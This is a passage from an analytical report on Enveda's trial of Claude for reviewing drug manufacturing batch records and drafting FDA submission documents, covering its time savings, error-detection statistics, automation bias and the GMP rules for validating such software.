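The formula also limits how many flags there could have been in Enveda's timed run. Even if adjudication filled the whole three hours, there was time for at most 30 flags at 6 minutes each, or 90 at 2 minutes. Several hundred flags would have left less than a minute for each.

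Repeated runs raise the total again. According to Health Data Management, the checker identified the 11 issues "across multiple runs", while the three hours are for one run. If a company needed three runs to be confident of catching everything, it would pay for the computing three times and have a longer pooled list to judge. With the same invented values and 35 different flags among the three runs, the total is

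20 + 3 × 40 + 35 × 6 = 350 minutes

or a little under six hours. The saving against 26 hours would be 78%, which is still large.

### Why one timed run can't show the spread

A second packet might have given 85% or 50%. The usual measure of how much such results vary is the standard deviation:

*s* = √(sum of (each result − mean)² ÷ (*n* − 1))

With one result, the mean is that result, so the top of the fraction is zero. The bottom is also zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. A single measurement can't show whether the variation is large or small.

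Suppose Enveda had timed five packets and found savings of 89%, 85%, 62%, 91% and 48%. The mean would be 75%, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval for the long-run average would run from about 51% to 99%, so even five packets would leave that average quite uncertain. If Enveda had timed only the first packet, it would have calculated the saving correctly and reported 89%.

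Some manufacturers type their records and others write them by hand. A smooth production run produces a thin file with few problems, while a troubled one produces a stack of deviation reports, each of which the checker has to match to the right step. The people also differ, as do repeated runs of the checker on the same pages. Timing more runs on Enveda's packet would show how much the checker varies between runs, but not how another factory's handwriting would affect the result.

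More timings also wouldn't remove a bias that affects all of them in the same direction. If the person who adjudicated the flags had already read the packet as one of the four reviewers, they knew where the problems were and could judge the flags faster than a newcomer. If the software's developers improved their instructions after earlier runs on these pages, the timed run had an advantage that it wouldn't have on an unfamiliar packet. The reviewers may also have read more slowly and carefully than usual if they knew that the software would be compared against their work.

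### A better test

A stronger test would start with perhaps twelve packets from several manufacturers, none of which the developers had used to build or adjust the checker. Each packet would go through both kinds of review, with different reviewers for each so that nobody saw the same pages twice.

Packets and methods should be assigned to reviewers at random. Otherwise, a fast reviewer could end up with the checker and a slow one without it. If the fast reviewer reads 60 pages an hour and the slow one reads 30, that difference alone would look like a 50% saving. Over twelve packets, each reviewer should use both methods about equally often, so that the checker's effect can be separated from the reviewer's speed.

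The checker would run three times on every packet, with a different adjudicator for each run. The testers would log set-up, computing, adjudication and correspondence separately, so another company could put its own values in the formula. The quality specialist would receive all the findings in one mixed list, without knowing whether each came from a person or the checker. A second specialist would judge the same list independently.

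This would take a lot of staff time at a company that wanted to get its chemists away from paperwork. If the packets were as long as Enveda's and took as long to review, the human readings would take 312 hours and the three checker runs another 108. The total of 420 hours is more than ten working weeks for one person.

A version that used reviews that have to happen anyway would take less work, because no packet would need a second review. The sponsor would toss a coin to decide whether to review each new packet by hand or with the checker, and log the hours and pages. The packets in the two groups would differ, so the sponsor would need more of them to get a clear answer, and it would learn less about what each method missed. But it would find out how many hours the checker saves in ordinary work, on records that weren't chosen for a test.

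## What the checker found and what it got wrong

Human reviewers found 11 actionable issues in the 1,061 pages (problems that someone has to correct or explain). Health Data Management reports that the checker identified all 11 "across multiple runs". In the timed run, it also flagged seven issues that the human reviewers had missed, which Enveda's team considered relevant and resolved with the manufacturer. The checker misread a handwritten note in that run, but marked it for verification.

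News reports give these numbers without describing any of the 18 issues, so it is hard to judge how serious they were. Wee's phrase "seven major findings" suggests that the extra ones were serious. In European inspections, a major deficiency is roughly one that may lead to a product that doesn't match its authorisation, or that departs badly from GMP. On the invented page from earlier, the damp powder with no deviation report could count as major. The wrong sum would usually be minor, but in that example it hid a yield above the permitted range.

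The test's standard, what an auditor would be likely to raise, is too broad to settle whether all seven findings were major in the inspectors' sense. "Resolved with the manufacturer" doesn't settle it either, since it could describe a one-line explanation from an operator or a long investigation. If they were all major, then Enveda's reviewers, its consultants and probably the manufacturer's quality unit had overlooked serious faults in a drug meant for patients, which would matter more than the time saved.

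### One run or several

"Across multiple runs" could mean that every run found all 11 issues, or that each run found some and together they found all 11. 日本時事新聞 and 龙, in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, follow Anthropic's post but don't mention separate runs. They report only that Claude found the 11 issues and seven more, so their readers would naturally assume that a single run of under three hours found all 18.

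The difference matters because the 89% saving is for one run. Suppose there were three runs, and that each had the same independent chance of finding any given issue:

| Chance of finding a given issue in one run | One run finds all 11 | Three runs together find all 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 9% | 92% |
| 60% | 0.4% | 48% |

A checker that misses 40% of the issues on each run would still have about an even chance of finding all 11 across three independent runs. Real runs are not fully independent, but a perfect pooled result is still weak evidence of how well a single run performs.

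The timed run may well have found more issues than the human reviewers anyway. It found seven that they had missed, so it needed to find only five of their 11 to beat them 12 to 11. But it would then have missed six issues that the reviewers caught, and a company that had replaced its reviewers with the checker would not have known about them.

### How much 11 out of 11 can tell

Recall is the share of the real problems that a reviewer or a program finds. Measured against the human list, the checker's pooled recall was 100%, but 11 is a small number. If the true recall is *p*, the chance of finding all 11 is *p*¹¹. The usual exact 95% interval stops at the value of *p* for which this chance is 2.5%:

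*p* = 0.025^(1/11) ≈ 0.715

The result is compatible with a true recall as low as about 72%. A checker with that recall would still find all 11 about once in 40 tries.

The 72% is the recall for all the runs combined. If there were three independent runs, each could have found only about 34% of the issues and the combined figure would still be 72%. That is an extreme case, and the seven extra issues found in the timed run make it less plausible but don't rule it out. A table showing which run found which issue would settle much of this.

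The 11 issues were also ones that people had found, not a random sample of the problems in the packet, so they probably included a disproportionate number of obvious ones, such as an empty box on a tidy page. The checker's recall could be lower on problems that people tend to miss. It found some of those, as the seven extra issues show, but we don't know what fraction.

The human reviewers found 11 of the 18 known issues, or 61%. That is their combined result, not the average reviewer's. The exact interval around the 61% is also wide, from about 36% to 83%.

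### Issues that nobody found

The list of 18 issues includes only those that the people or the checker found. It leaves out any that both missed, so both recall figures may be too high. If the checker's 18 finds were only 72% of the real issues, for example, the packet would contain about 25, and human recall would fall from 61% to 44%.

Ecologists have a method for estimating what two searches both missed. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, tag them, release them and fish again. If half the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake. Applied to the two reviews, the estimate is

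total issues ≈ found by people × found by checker ÷ found by both

If the timed run found all 11 issues from the human review plus its own seven, the estimated total is 11 × 18 ÷ 11 = 18, and the two reviews together found every issue. If it found nine of the 11, the estimate is 11 × 16 ÷ 9, or about 20. If it found six, the estimate is 11 × 13 ÷ 6, or about 24, which would mean that both reviews missed about six issues.

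These estimates are probably too low, because the method assumes that an issue one side finds is no easier than average for the other to find. In fact, both sides are likely to notice a large empty signature box and to miss a faint correction. Their lists therefore overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the search look more complete than it was. Both sides may also miss false entries that look normal, such as a time that an operator made up at the end of a shift.

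### False flags and the misread note

Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be real problems:

precision = real problems flagged ÷ all flags

Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the total number of flags. The timed run made between seven and 18 correct flags, depending on how many of the issues the human reviewers found it also caught. None of the news reports gives the total number of flags, and nobody can calculate the precision without it.

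The three-hour run left time to judge at most 30 flags at six minutes each, or 90 at two minutes each. If 18 flags were real, precision would be at least 60% in the first case and 20% in the second. The misread note may have been the only false flag, in which case precision would be 18 out of 19, or 95%. A range from 20% to 95% is too wide to help much when a company is deciding how many adjudicators it needs.

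Even a published precision figure wouldn't transfer directly to another company, because precision depends on how many faults the records contain. Suppose the checker flags all 18 faults in a packet and raises 12 false flags. Its precision is 60%. If the same checker flags all three faults in another packet of the same length and again raises 12 false flags, its precision is 20%. The number of false flags per hundred pages would be a more useful figure to publish, with typed and handwritten pages counted separately.

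The misreading of the handwritten note is the only specific mistake described in the published accounts. It did little harm because the checker marked the note for verification, so a person knew to look at the original. A program should handle doubtful readings this way, but one example doesn't show how reliably the checker marks them, since an unmarked misreading would have been much harder to notice.

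If a misreading made a faulty value look normal, Enveda could discover it only if a human reviewer had caught the same entry. The checker's combined runs found all 11 issues that human reviewers found, so no misreading hid any of those 11 in every run. The test can't rule out misreadings that hid other faults.

### How often people miss errors

Enveda's human reviewers had a recall of 61%, which is not unusually low. Other experiments have produced similar or worse results. In the most informative ones, the experimenters planted errors in a document, so they knew exactly how many there were.

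Raymond Panko did this in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, published in 1999. He gave 60 students a spreadsheet with planted errors and asked them to inspect it. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors on average. In groups of three, they found 83%. If three people with a 63% chance each had missed errors independently, together they would have found

1 − 0.37³ ≈ 95%

The gap between 95% and 83% suggests that people tend to miss the same errors.

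Experts do badly too when the errors require judgement. For the 2008 paper *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent a medical journal's reviewers papers with nine major planted errors. On the first paper, the reviewers reported an average of 2.6 of the nine. Training made little difference. The average probably understates how many errors they noticed, because a peer reviewer may not bother to mention an error, or may stop listing errors after deciding to reject the paper. Batch record reviewers have less freedom to leave errors out, because their job is to list every fault.

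Faults can be easier to miss when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, from 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything give up on each picture sooner. Manufacturing records are closer to the one-in-a-hundred case, since nearly all their entries are correct.

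None of these experiments used batch records, and the students who worked with a spreadsheet weren't quality professionals. Still, the experiments make Enveda's result believable, because they suggest that a human review of 1,061 pages would probably miss something.

### How language models do on other documents

Tests of language models on scientific papers have given very different results. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Guijin Son and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers containing 91 known errors, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best of the models tested, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors again, so it is worth asking what a single run of Enveda's checker found.

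Later that year, Federico Bianchi and colleagues used a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in published AI papers. Their paper, *To Err Is Human*, reports that human experts examined 316 of the possible mistakes the checker flagged and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%.

The jump from 6% to 83% is due only partly to newer models, because the two tests also counted false flags differently. SPOT compared the models' answers with a fixed list, so a model got no credit for finding a genuine error that wasn't on the list. Bianchi's experts judged each flag on its merits. If Enveda had scored its checker only against the 11 issues that humans found, the seven extra finds would have counted as false flags, and its precision would have been at most 61% (11 out of 18). The seven are known to be real only because Enveda had people judge the extra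 flags.

Both studies used models that OpenAI has since replaced, so their figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. They also tested a different task. A batch record usually states the permitted limit right next to the measurement, whereas an error in a paper may take specialist knowledge to recognise. But batch records, unlike published papers, are often handwritten, which can make them harder to read. The only good way to predict how a checker will do on manufacturing records is to test it on them.

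### When the software raises no flag

People who work with an automated aid tend to rely on it too much, which psychologists call **automation bias**. They overlook problems that the aid doesn't report, and they sometimes follow its advice when other evidence shows it is wrong.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both effects in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students watched gauges, which were always correct, in a simple flight simulation. Some also had a computer that alerted them to events and was usually right. When the computer failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer.

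Professionals show a similar pattern. In a 2004 study, *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues had one group of specialists read breast X-rays with software that marked suspicious areas, and a separate group read the same images without it. When the software had failed to mark a cancer, readers using it made the right decision 21% of the time, against 46% for readers without it. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers deliberately included many cases in which the software failed and didn't assign readers to the two groups at random.

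Experience only partly protects people from accepting an AI system's mistakes. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In record review, the equivalent danger is that a checker adds a confident explanation to its flag, such as "probably a missing page", and the adjudicator closes the flag without looking for the page.

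At Enveda, the adjudicators had no time to read the pages without flags, so missing flags were a risk whether or not the adjudicators trusted the checker too much. Automation bias matters more to a company that keeps its full human review and adds the checker as a precaution.

Suppose a set of records has 100 real issues and the checker flags 80 of them. Careful readers would find 60% of the other 20, or 12, bringing the total to 92. If the readers relax because the checker has already checked the pages, and their success rate halves to 30%, they would find six, for a total of 86. That is still far better than the 60 that readers would have found alone, but the company would be paying for a full reading that catches only half as many of the issues the checker missed.

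Industry advice on AI in manufacturing records usually asks for human supervision. In *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation*, Anderson reports on a panel that saw AI as a way to speed up review, provided it stays "firmly under human quality oversight". This is sensible, but a person who looks only at flags can catch the checker's false alarms and not the errors it missed, so somebody also has to check the unflagged parts of the record.

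### Planted errors and spot checks

Airports deal with a similar problem by using software to insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. The screener learns immediately afterwards that the weapon wasn't there. This keeps threats from becoming so rare that screeners stop expecting them, and gives the airport a record of how many fake weapons each screener misses.

A drug company could test the checker by planting errors in copies of its records, such as a missing signature, a changed lot number or a water content above its limit, and counting how many the checker flags. The changes must stay out of the official record, where they would be falsification. Enveda's set-up suits this test well because the checker already works from read-only copies. The company would also need a list of the planted errors so that nobody reports them to the manufacturer as real.

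Planted errors could also make up for the small number of issues in the Enveda test. With 11 issues and no misses, the lower limit for recall is about 72%. A single run would have to find all of 36 planted errors to raise that limit to 90%, or all of 72 to raise it to 95%. The main weakness is that somebody has to think of the errors. People plant missing signatures and impossible dates because these are easy to invent, and a checker that finds all of them may still overlook a deviation report that subtly contradicts the batch record. Real faults from old, closed investigations would make a harder test.

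Spot checks find real omissions without anyone having to imagine in advance what they might be. A reviewer who hasn't seen the checker's flags reads a random selection of the records, and the company compares the reviewer's findings with the flags. At the pace of Enveda's human review, reading 100 of the 1,061 pages would take about two and a half hours. Adding that to the three-hour run would reduce the time saved from 89% to about 79%.

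A small sample will often miss the problem, though. If the checker had overlooked ten issues on ten different pages, and the reviewer noticed 60% of the issues on the sampled pages, the chance of finding at least one would be about 44%, so a clean spot check on one packet is weak evidence that the checker caught everything. Over ten packets like this, the checks should turn up about six of the 100 overlooked issues, enough to show that the checker is missing issues and perhaps what kind.

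It would help to select whole production steps, with their certificates and deviation reports, because a random sample of single pages would usually separate an entry from the page that contradicts it.

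## Drafting regulatory documents with Claude

Enveda also had Claude write first drafts of two documents for an investigational new drug application (IND), a request to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test a drug in people. According to 日本時事新聞, Claude finished one in four hours, compared with about three months by hand. Enveda's normal human review found one minor error in the other.

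### Which documents they were

One of the drafts was an investigator's brochure, which summarizes what is known about an experimental drug for the doctors who run its trials. Health Data Management reports that Enveda's reviewers corrected a unit-conversion error in the brochure before the company sent it to the FDA.

This is probably the "one minor error". Both articles describe the same small project, and in both, Enveda's own reviewers caught a single mistake. If the match is right, the four-hour draft was the other document. But 日本時事新聞 names neither document, and Health Data Management doesn't give a drafting time for the brochure. Claude may therefore have written the brochure in four hours, and the minor error may have been a different mistake in a different document.

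Neither article names the second document. Besides the brochure, an IND contains a trial protocol, summaries of laboratory and animal studies, and a section on chemistry, manufacturing and controls. The manufacturing section is a reasonable guess, because Enveda had already connected its manufacturing documents to Claude. The study summaries are also possible, because Enveda had previously used AI in Benchling's software for reports on laboratory and animal work. Benchling says that simple first drafts took one working day instead of a week.

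"Minor" is a surprising word for a unit error, since confusing milligrams with micrograms changes a quantity by a factor of a thousand. The word would fit an error in a solvent volume in a description of methods, but would be strange for an error in a dose. Neither article gives the quantity.

### What the four hours and the three months include

The four-hour figure covers a first draft and excludes later review and revision. It may also exclude the time staff spent collecting source files and writing instructions for Claude.

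The three months could mean full-time work by one person, which would be about 520 hours. They could also mean the calendar time until the document was ready, including days spent waiting for laboratory results and colleagues' comments.

*Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026) cites an industry baseline for another kind of document, the clinical study report, which presents the results of a finished trial. Writing one takes about 120 hours over four weeks, but 83 days pass between the day the trial data become final and the day the company approves the report. If writing took up the same share of Enveda's three months, it took about 130 hours.

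Measured against 130 hours, a four-hour draft saves 97% of the writing time. Against 520 hours, it saves 99%. The gain on the calendar is much smaller. If the four weeks of writing fall within the 83 days and nothing else happens during them, a draft that appeared instantly would bring approval forward by

28 ÷ 83 ≈ 34%

Even that assumes people can review Claude's draft as quickly as a colleague's. So the four hours and the three months are comparable only if the three months were drafting time alone, and neither article says they were.

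### What other companies timed

Anthropic has published savings both above and below 89% for similar work. Its *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* describes how the Danish drug company cut the time to produce clinical study documentation from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Its *Bluenote powers intelligent agents for life sciences with Claude* reports a 50–75% gain in regulatory and compliance documents for clients of Bluenote, which builds AI software for such paperwork. Anthropic's *Life sciences AI adoption index* lists both figures.

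They probably measure different things. The table adds two more figures for clinical study reports, one for the drug company Merck from Baser's review and one that an executive at the software company Yseop gave to Drug Discovery and Development:

| Company | Before | With AI | What the figure covers | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Over 10 weeks | 10 minutes | Probably the software's running time | Over 99.9% |
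| Novo Nordisk | Not given | Not given | Writing, before review | 90% |
| Bluenote's clients | Not given | Not given | "Production", not defined | 50–75% |
| Merck | 180 hours | 80 hours | A draft that people have fully reviewed | 56% |
| Yseop's clients | Not given | Not given | Drafting, typical case | About 30% |

A clinical study report can run to 300 pages, which nobody can read in ten minutes, so Novo Nordisk's ten-minute figure can't include review. The ten-week figure for the old process may well include it, because Anthropic describes that process as months of writing, reviews, rewrites and approvals. The 90% reduction is a more useful figure for another company. It would cut ten weeks of writing to one.

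Novo Nordisk also reports that it has cut review cycles in half. Suppose, for illustration, that the old ten weeks consisted of four weeks of writing and six of review. Cutting the writing by 90% and the review by half would leave 3.4 weeks. That 66% saving would be excellent, but the process would still take far longer than ten minutes. The company's software also fills in the details of each trial using text that its experts have already approved. A small firm preparing its first few applications has much less approved text to reuse.

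Bluenote's "50–75%" could be a reduction in time or an increase in speed. A document that used to take 100 hours would now take 25 to 50 hours on the first reading, or 57 to 67 on the second. One client, the cancer diagnostics company Guardant Health, says it gets first drafts in minutes rather than days. That is a saving of well over 75%, so Bluenote's lower figure probably includes some of the work people do on the draft afterwards.

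Merck's figures most clearly distinguish the time its software spends drafting from the time people spend on the document. The software can produce a first draft in as little as five minutes, but a fully reviewed draft still takes 80 hours. Almost all of that is human work, so a faster model would barely reduce the total, though a better first draft might.

Baser found reported savings of 40% to 97% in regulatory writing. All the reports came from companies that used or sold the software, and none had a control group writing similar documents by hand during the same period. Without one, it is hard to separate time saved by the software from time saved by other changes a company may have made when introducing it, such as tidying up its templates and approval steps.

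### How good the drafts are

The most detailed test of quality comes from the drug company Takeda and the software firm Weave. Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, used Weave's software to write new summaries of the laboratory and animal studies for two INDs that the FDA had already cleared. It produced one set in 3.7 hours, from 18,870 pages of study reports, and the other in 2.6 hours, from 11,425 pages. Takeda's writers estimated that the same job took about 100 hours by hand.

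An experienced regulatory writer scored the drafts in seven categories. Overall, they earned 70% and 78% of the possible points. Correctness was above 89% in every part, but the toxicology sections scored low on completeness (32% and 59%) and lower on emphasis (7% and 37%). The software described methods at length and gave too little space to results. Its text was three to five times as long as an expert's, so a doctor would have had to search through it for signs of harm.

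The paper reports no critical errors, which is hard to reconcile with its own definition. The researchers defined critical errors in advance, giving as examples a wrong statement of the highest dose at which animals show no harm and the omission of the mandatory analysis that confirms how much drug the animals' doses contained. The drafts assigned "no harm" doses to test-tube experiments, which involve no animals, and omitted the dose analysis every time it was required. Perhaps the assessor thought that none of these cases would mislead a regulator. Still, anyone who read only "no critical errors" would think the drafts were much better than they were.

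Enveda's "one minor error" has a similar problem. A reviewer who adds a missing result or moves a safety finding to the top of a page may count that as editing rather than correcting an error.

The 3.7 hours also don't include editing. Eser and colleagues found that 70–80% of cases needed cutting and 60–70% needed reordering. If that took 30 hours (a guess, since the study stopped at the first draft), the total for the first IND would be about 34 hours, and the saving would fall from 96% to 66%. When a person has spent 100 hours on a draft, they have usually done some of this editing already.

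Weave's software ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, and current models are much better, so its error rates are a poor guide to Claude's today. Wordiness may persist longer than those errors. Baser describes a more recent kind of test, on a dossier for US health insurers, in which the AI draft was about 90% complete and took about 80% less time but contained repetition in every section.

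### Why drafting needs a different review

When Enveda's checker raises a false flag on a batch record, a person spends a few minutes checking the page and closing the flag, and the record doesn't change. But if Claude writes a wrong number in a brochure, that number goes to the FDA and the trial's doctors unless somebody notices it.

The reviewer of a draft also has no list of flags, so someone has to trace every figure to its source. For a brochure with 600 figures, at two minutes each, that takes 20 hours, five times the four hours spent on the draft. If the software links each figure to its source page and each check then takes 30 seconds, the total drops to five hours. Bluenote's chief technology officer cites this kind of tracing as a reason for using Claude.

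People don't always check AI output line by line. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, health professionals who used AI for documents such as discharge summaries said they checked an average of 70% of its outputs this way. About 64% had come across an error that mattered clinically, and those who trusted the AI more checked less completely. Regulatory documents usually go through several reviewers, so the share checked line by line may be higher.

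Enveda reported the one error its reviewers found in the brochure, but they may have missed others. In the manufacturing records, human reviewers found 61% of the known issues. If Enveda's reviewers caught errors in the brochure at the same rate, one found error would suggest about 1.6 in total. This estimate is very rough because it relies on a single error, and a wrong unit in a text may be easier to spot than a missing signature among a thousand pages.

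### A dose in the wrong unit

Suppose an animal study found that 800 micrograms (µg) per kilogram of body weight was the highest daily dose that did male dogs no harm. Females showed harm at that dose. The brochure gives doses in milligrams (mg), so the drafter has to convert:

800 µg/kg ÷ 1,000 = 0.8 mg/kg

One common way to estimate a cautious first dose for people is to divide by 1.8, which adjusts for the difference in body size between dogs and humans, multiply by a body weight of 60 kg, and divide by 10 as a safety margin. If the trial were in men only, this would give

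0.8 ÷ 1.8 × 60 ÷ 10 ≈ 2.7 mg

If the drafter changes the unit but not the number, the brochure gives 800 mg/kg and the first dose becomes 2.7 grams. A doctor would query that at once, because it would take several large tablets. If the drafter misplaces the decimal point by one place and writes 8 mg/kg, the first dose becomes 27 mg, which looks like an ordinary pill but removes the whole safety margin.

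| Check | "800 mg/kg" | "8 mg/kg" | "0.8 mg/kg in dogs" (true only of males) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor reads the draft alone | Caught | Probably missed | Missed |
| Someone compares the dose with other mentions in the draft | Caught, unless the error is repeated | Caught, unless the error is repeated | Caught only if another passage mentions the females |
| Code compares the number with the study report | Caught | Caught | Missed |
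| A person reads the sentence beside the study report | Caught | Caught | Caught |

The code converts both values to the same unit and divides one by the other. For the misplaced decimal point, the result is

(8 × 1,000) ÷ 800 = 10

and anything noticeably different from 1 raises a flag. PROVE, a system for checking clinical trial reports, divides the work in this way. As its developers explain in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026), language models find and extract the content, but separate code does the arithmetic, and the models don't decide whether a number is right. The developers also point to late corrections in material for cancer drug advisory committees, where wrong sums and denominators had got through to the final documents. Companies would benefit from such a check on text that people wrote, too.

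The code misses a wrong unit if the source text was misread. Some older documents have the µ typed in the Symbol font, where it shares a code with the letter m, so a program that loses the font turns "µg" into "mg". If the drafter and the code both use that faulty text, both values are 800 mg/kg, the ratio is exactly 1, and the code raises no flag. Someone has to check the original page, or the code needs a separate rule that flags implausibly large doses.

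Unit errors are still among the easier ones to fix. *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026) sorts the mistakes that language models make with details in regulatory documents into five types. A wrong limit or unit is usually confined to a single number or word. The other types, which change whom a rule applies to, how binding it is or when it takes effect, are subtler and often more serious. Leaving out the word "male" is a mistake about whom a finding applies to. The brochure's arithmetic would still be correct, but a trial that included women could start them on a dose calculated from an amount that had harmed female dogs.

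## What the rules require when AI helps to review records

Enveda answers to the FDA for a wrong dose in a brochure whether a person or Claude wrote it, and it also answers for a fault that slips through the review of a batch record. US rules make that review compulsory. They are in Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), which covers the manufacture of finished drugs:

- Section 211.188 requires a record for every batch, with the dates, weights, test results and yield, and the identity of the people who performed and checked each significant step.
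- Section 211.192 requires the quality unit to review and approve all production records before the company releases the batch. The company must also investigate any unexplained discrepancy, even if the batch has already gone out.
- Section 211.22 gives the quality unit the power to approve or reject drugs, including those that another company made under contract.

Because of the rule on contracts, Enveda can't leave the whole review to its manufacturer. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), an FDA warning letter to a small drug maker in Michigan, holds a company responsible for the quality of its drugs regardless of its agreements with an outside factory.

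These sections date from 1978 and don't specify how many people must read a record, or whether software may do some of the reading. Part 211 allows automated equipment to replace one of the two people who perform and check certain steps, such as weighing an ingredient or calculating a yield, as long as a person checks that the equipment worked properly. This permission doesn't cover the quality unit's review.

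### Which rules cover a Phase 2 drug

Since 2008, the FDA has exempted most drugs used in Phase 1 trials, the first tests in people, from Part 211. A drug loses the exemption once its sponsor makes it available for a Phase 2 trial, so the full rules apply to tablets for a trial like Enveda's.

Part 211 covers only finished drugs, so it does not apply to the active ingredient in those tablets. US law requires GMP for ingredients in general terms, and regulators in both the US and the EU rely for the details on ICH Q7, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together regulators and drug companies. Under ICH Q7, the quality unit must review the records of critical production steps before a batch is released, but qualified production staff may review the rest. For trial material, the guideline also allows laboratory notebooks in place of formal batch records,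 but a quality unit independent of production must still approve or reject each batch.

What counts as a problem depends on which rules apply. On the invented page from earlier, the correct yield was 94.2% against a maximum of 92%. If that page were from a tablet record, the company would have to investigate, because section 211.192 lists an out-of-range yield as an example of a discrepancy. But the page recorded the production of an active ingredient, and under ICH Q7 companies aren't expected to investigate yield variations in trial material, because the process is still changing and its normal yield isn't yet well known. The wrong sum and the damp powder would need attention under either set of rules. The 1,061 pages could have come from either kind of production, and a checker that applied the wrong rules would flag harmless entries or miss real problems.

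The EU requires GMP and certification by a Qualified Person for trial drugs from Phase 1 onwards. A US company has to meet these requirements if it runs part of its trial there.

### Electronic records and validation

When a company keeps required records electronically, 21 CFR Part 11 applies. The system must keep an audit trail, an automatic log of who changed what and when. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. The company must also validate the system and document that it works as intended. In a guide for life sciences companies, Anthropic summarizes the practical demands as validated systems, controlled changes and complete audit trails. It warns that adding these after deployment can mean rebuilding the system.

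The EU's equivalent is Annex 11 of its GMP guide. It requires that when software replaces manual work, quality must not fall and the overall risk must not rise, which is a useful test for any checker. Regulators are revising the annex, and according to PharmTech (2025), the new version would strengthen the controls on audit trails, signatures, security and backups. The revision was still a draft in May 2026, according to slides from Ireland's medicines regulator, HPRA (2026).

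Most of these requirements apply to Enveda's document management system, which holds the original records, because the checker only reads copies. How far they also apply to the checker depends on how the company uses the checker's flags. If staff have read the whole packet, their signed review is the evidence that it was reviewed. If they have read only the flagged entries, the evidence is largely the flags and what staff decided about them. An inspector would then want to know who closed each flag, when and why, and which version of the software raised it. The company would have to keep this information as a GMP record and protect it from later changes.

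### Why a language model is hard to validate

To validate the rule that flags a water content above 0.5%, a tester might enter 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6% and expect a flag only for 0.6%. If ordinary code does the comparison, the result holds until someone changes the code. A language model reading a scan might flag the 0.6% in nine runs out of ten, and less often when the handwriting is bad.

That doesn't make validation impossible, but the test has to measure a rate. Suppose the checker catches 95% of a certain kind of fault and the company would be happy with that. If the company plants 20 such faults and insists that the checker find all of them, the chance of passing is

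0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

so a perfectly acceptable checker would fail almost two times in three. Allowing a few misses solves this problem but lets weaker checkers through, unless the test is larger:

| Planted faults | Misses allowed | Chance that a 95% checker passes | Chance that an 80% checker passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 36% | 1% |
| 20 | 2 | 92% | 21% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% | 0.6% |

A test with 100 faults separates the two checkers well. The company also has to set the limit beforehand and record every attempt. If it could repeat a test with 20 faults until the checker found them all, most checkers would eventually pass.

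Updates are harder to deal with than variation between runs. A validation result applies to the version the company tested, so if the supplier replaces the model the following week, the result doesn't cover the new one. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that the supplier of a hosted model can change the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters, and that the drug company may not be able to see the change.

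A contract can fix the model version and require the supplier to give notice before retiring it. The company can then test the new version on records with planted faults before switching. It should also repeat some of these tests regularly between version changes, since other parts of the supplier's service can change even when the model doesn't.

Drapeau raises two further difficulties, which seem less serious for record review. A company can't inspect the data used to train a commercial model, so it can't prove that its test documents weren't included. But batch records are confidential, and newly planted faults couldn't have been in the training data. Drapeau also notes that a model's explanation of its answer is just more output and may not reflect how the model reached that answer. A reviewer who can open the page and see 0.7% next to a limit of 0.5% doesn't need to trust the explanation,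 but when the checker flags nothing, the reviewer has no entry to look up.

### What the EU's draft on AI would require

In July 2025, European regulators and PIC/S, an international association of GMP inspectorates, published a draft annex on AI. *Annex 22* separates critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, from all others. For critical uses, it would allow only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". They may be used in non-critical work, but qualified and trained staff must make sure the output is suitable for its purpose.

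The draft doesn't define "direct", so a company could argue that a checker has no direct effect on quality because people decide what to do about each flag. That argument is plausible if people also read the rest of the record, but much less so if they skip pages because the checker didn't flag them.

Most of the draft sets out how to test the models it permits. Companies may apply the same principles, where they fit, to language models in non-critical work. By those principles, the Enveda test is far from a formal validation. The test data should cover common and rare variations, with enough cases in every subgroup to give statistical confidence. A company that distinguishes five kinds of fault and tests each on typed and handwritten pages would have ten subgroups. Showing a recall of at least 90% in each subgroup would take 36 planted faults, or 360 across all ten, compared with the 18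 known issues in Enveda's test.

The people who develop a model shouldn't have had access to the test data, and the company should verify the correct answers carefully, perhaps with several independent experts. At Enveda, one member of the quality team judged the findings.

The model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau thinks this will be a problem for most companies, because they have never measured how many errors their own reviewers miss. Enveda has a rough figure, since its reviewers found 11 of the 18 known issues, but planting faults in the records would give a better one.

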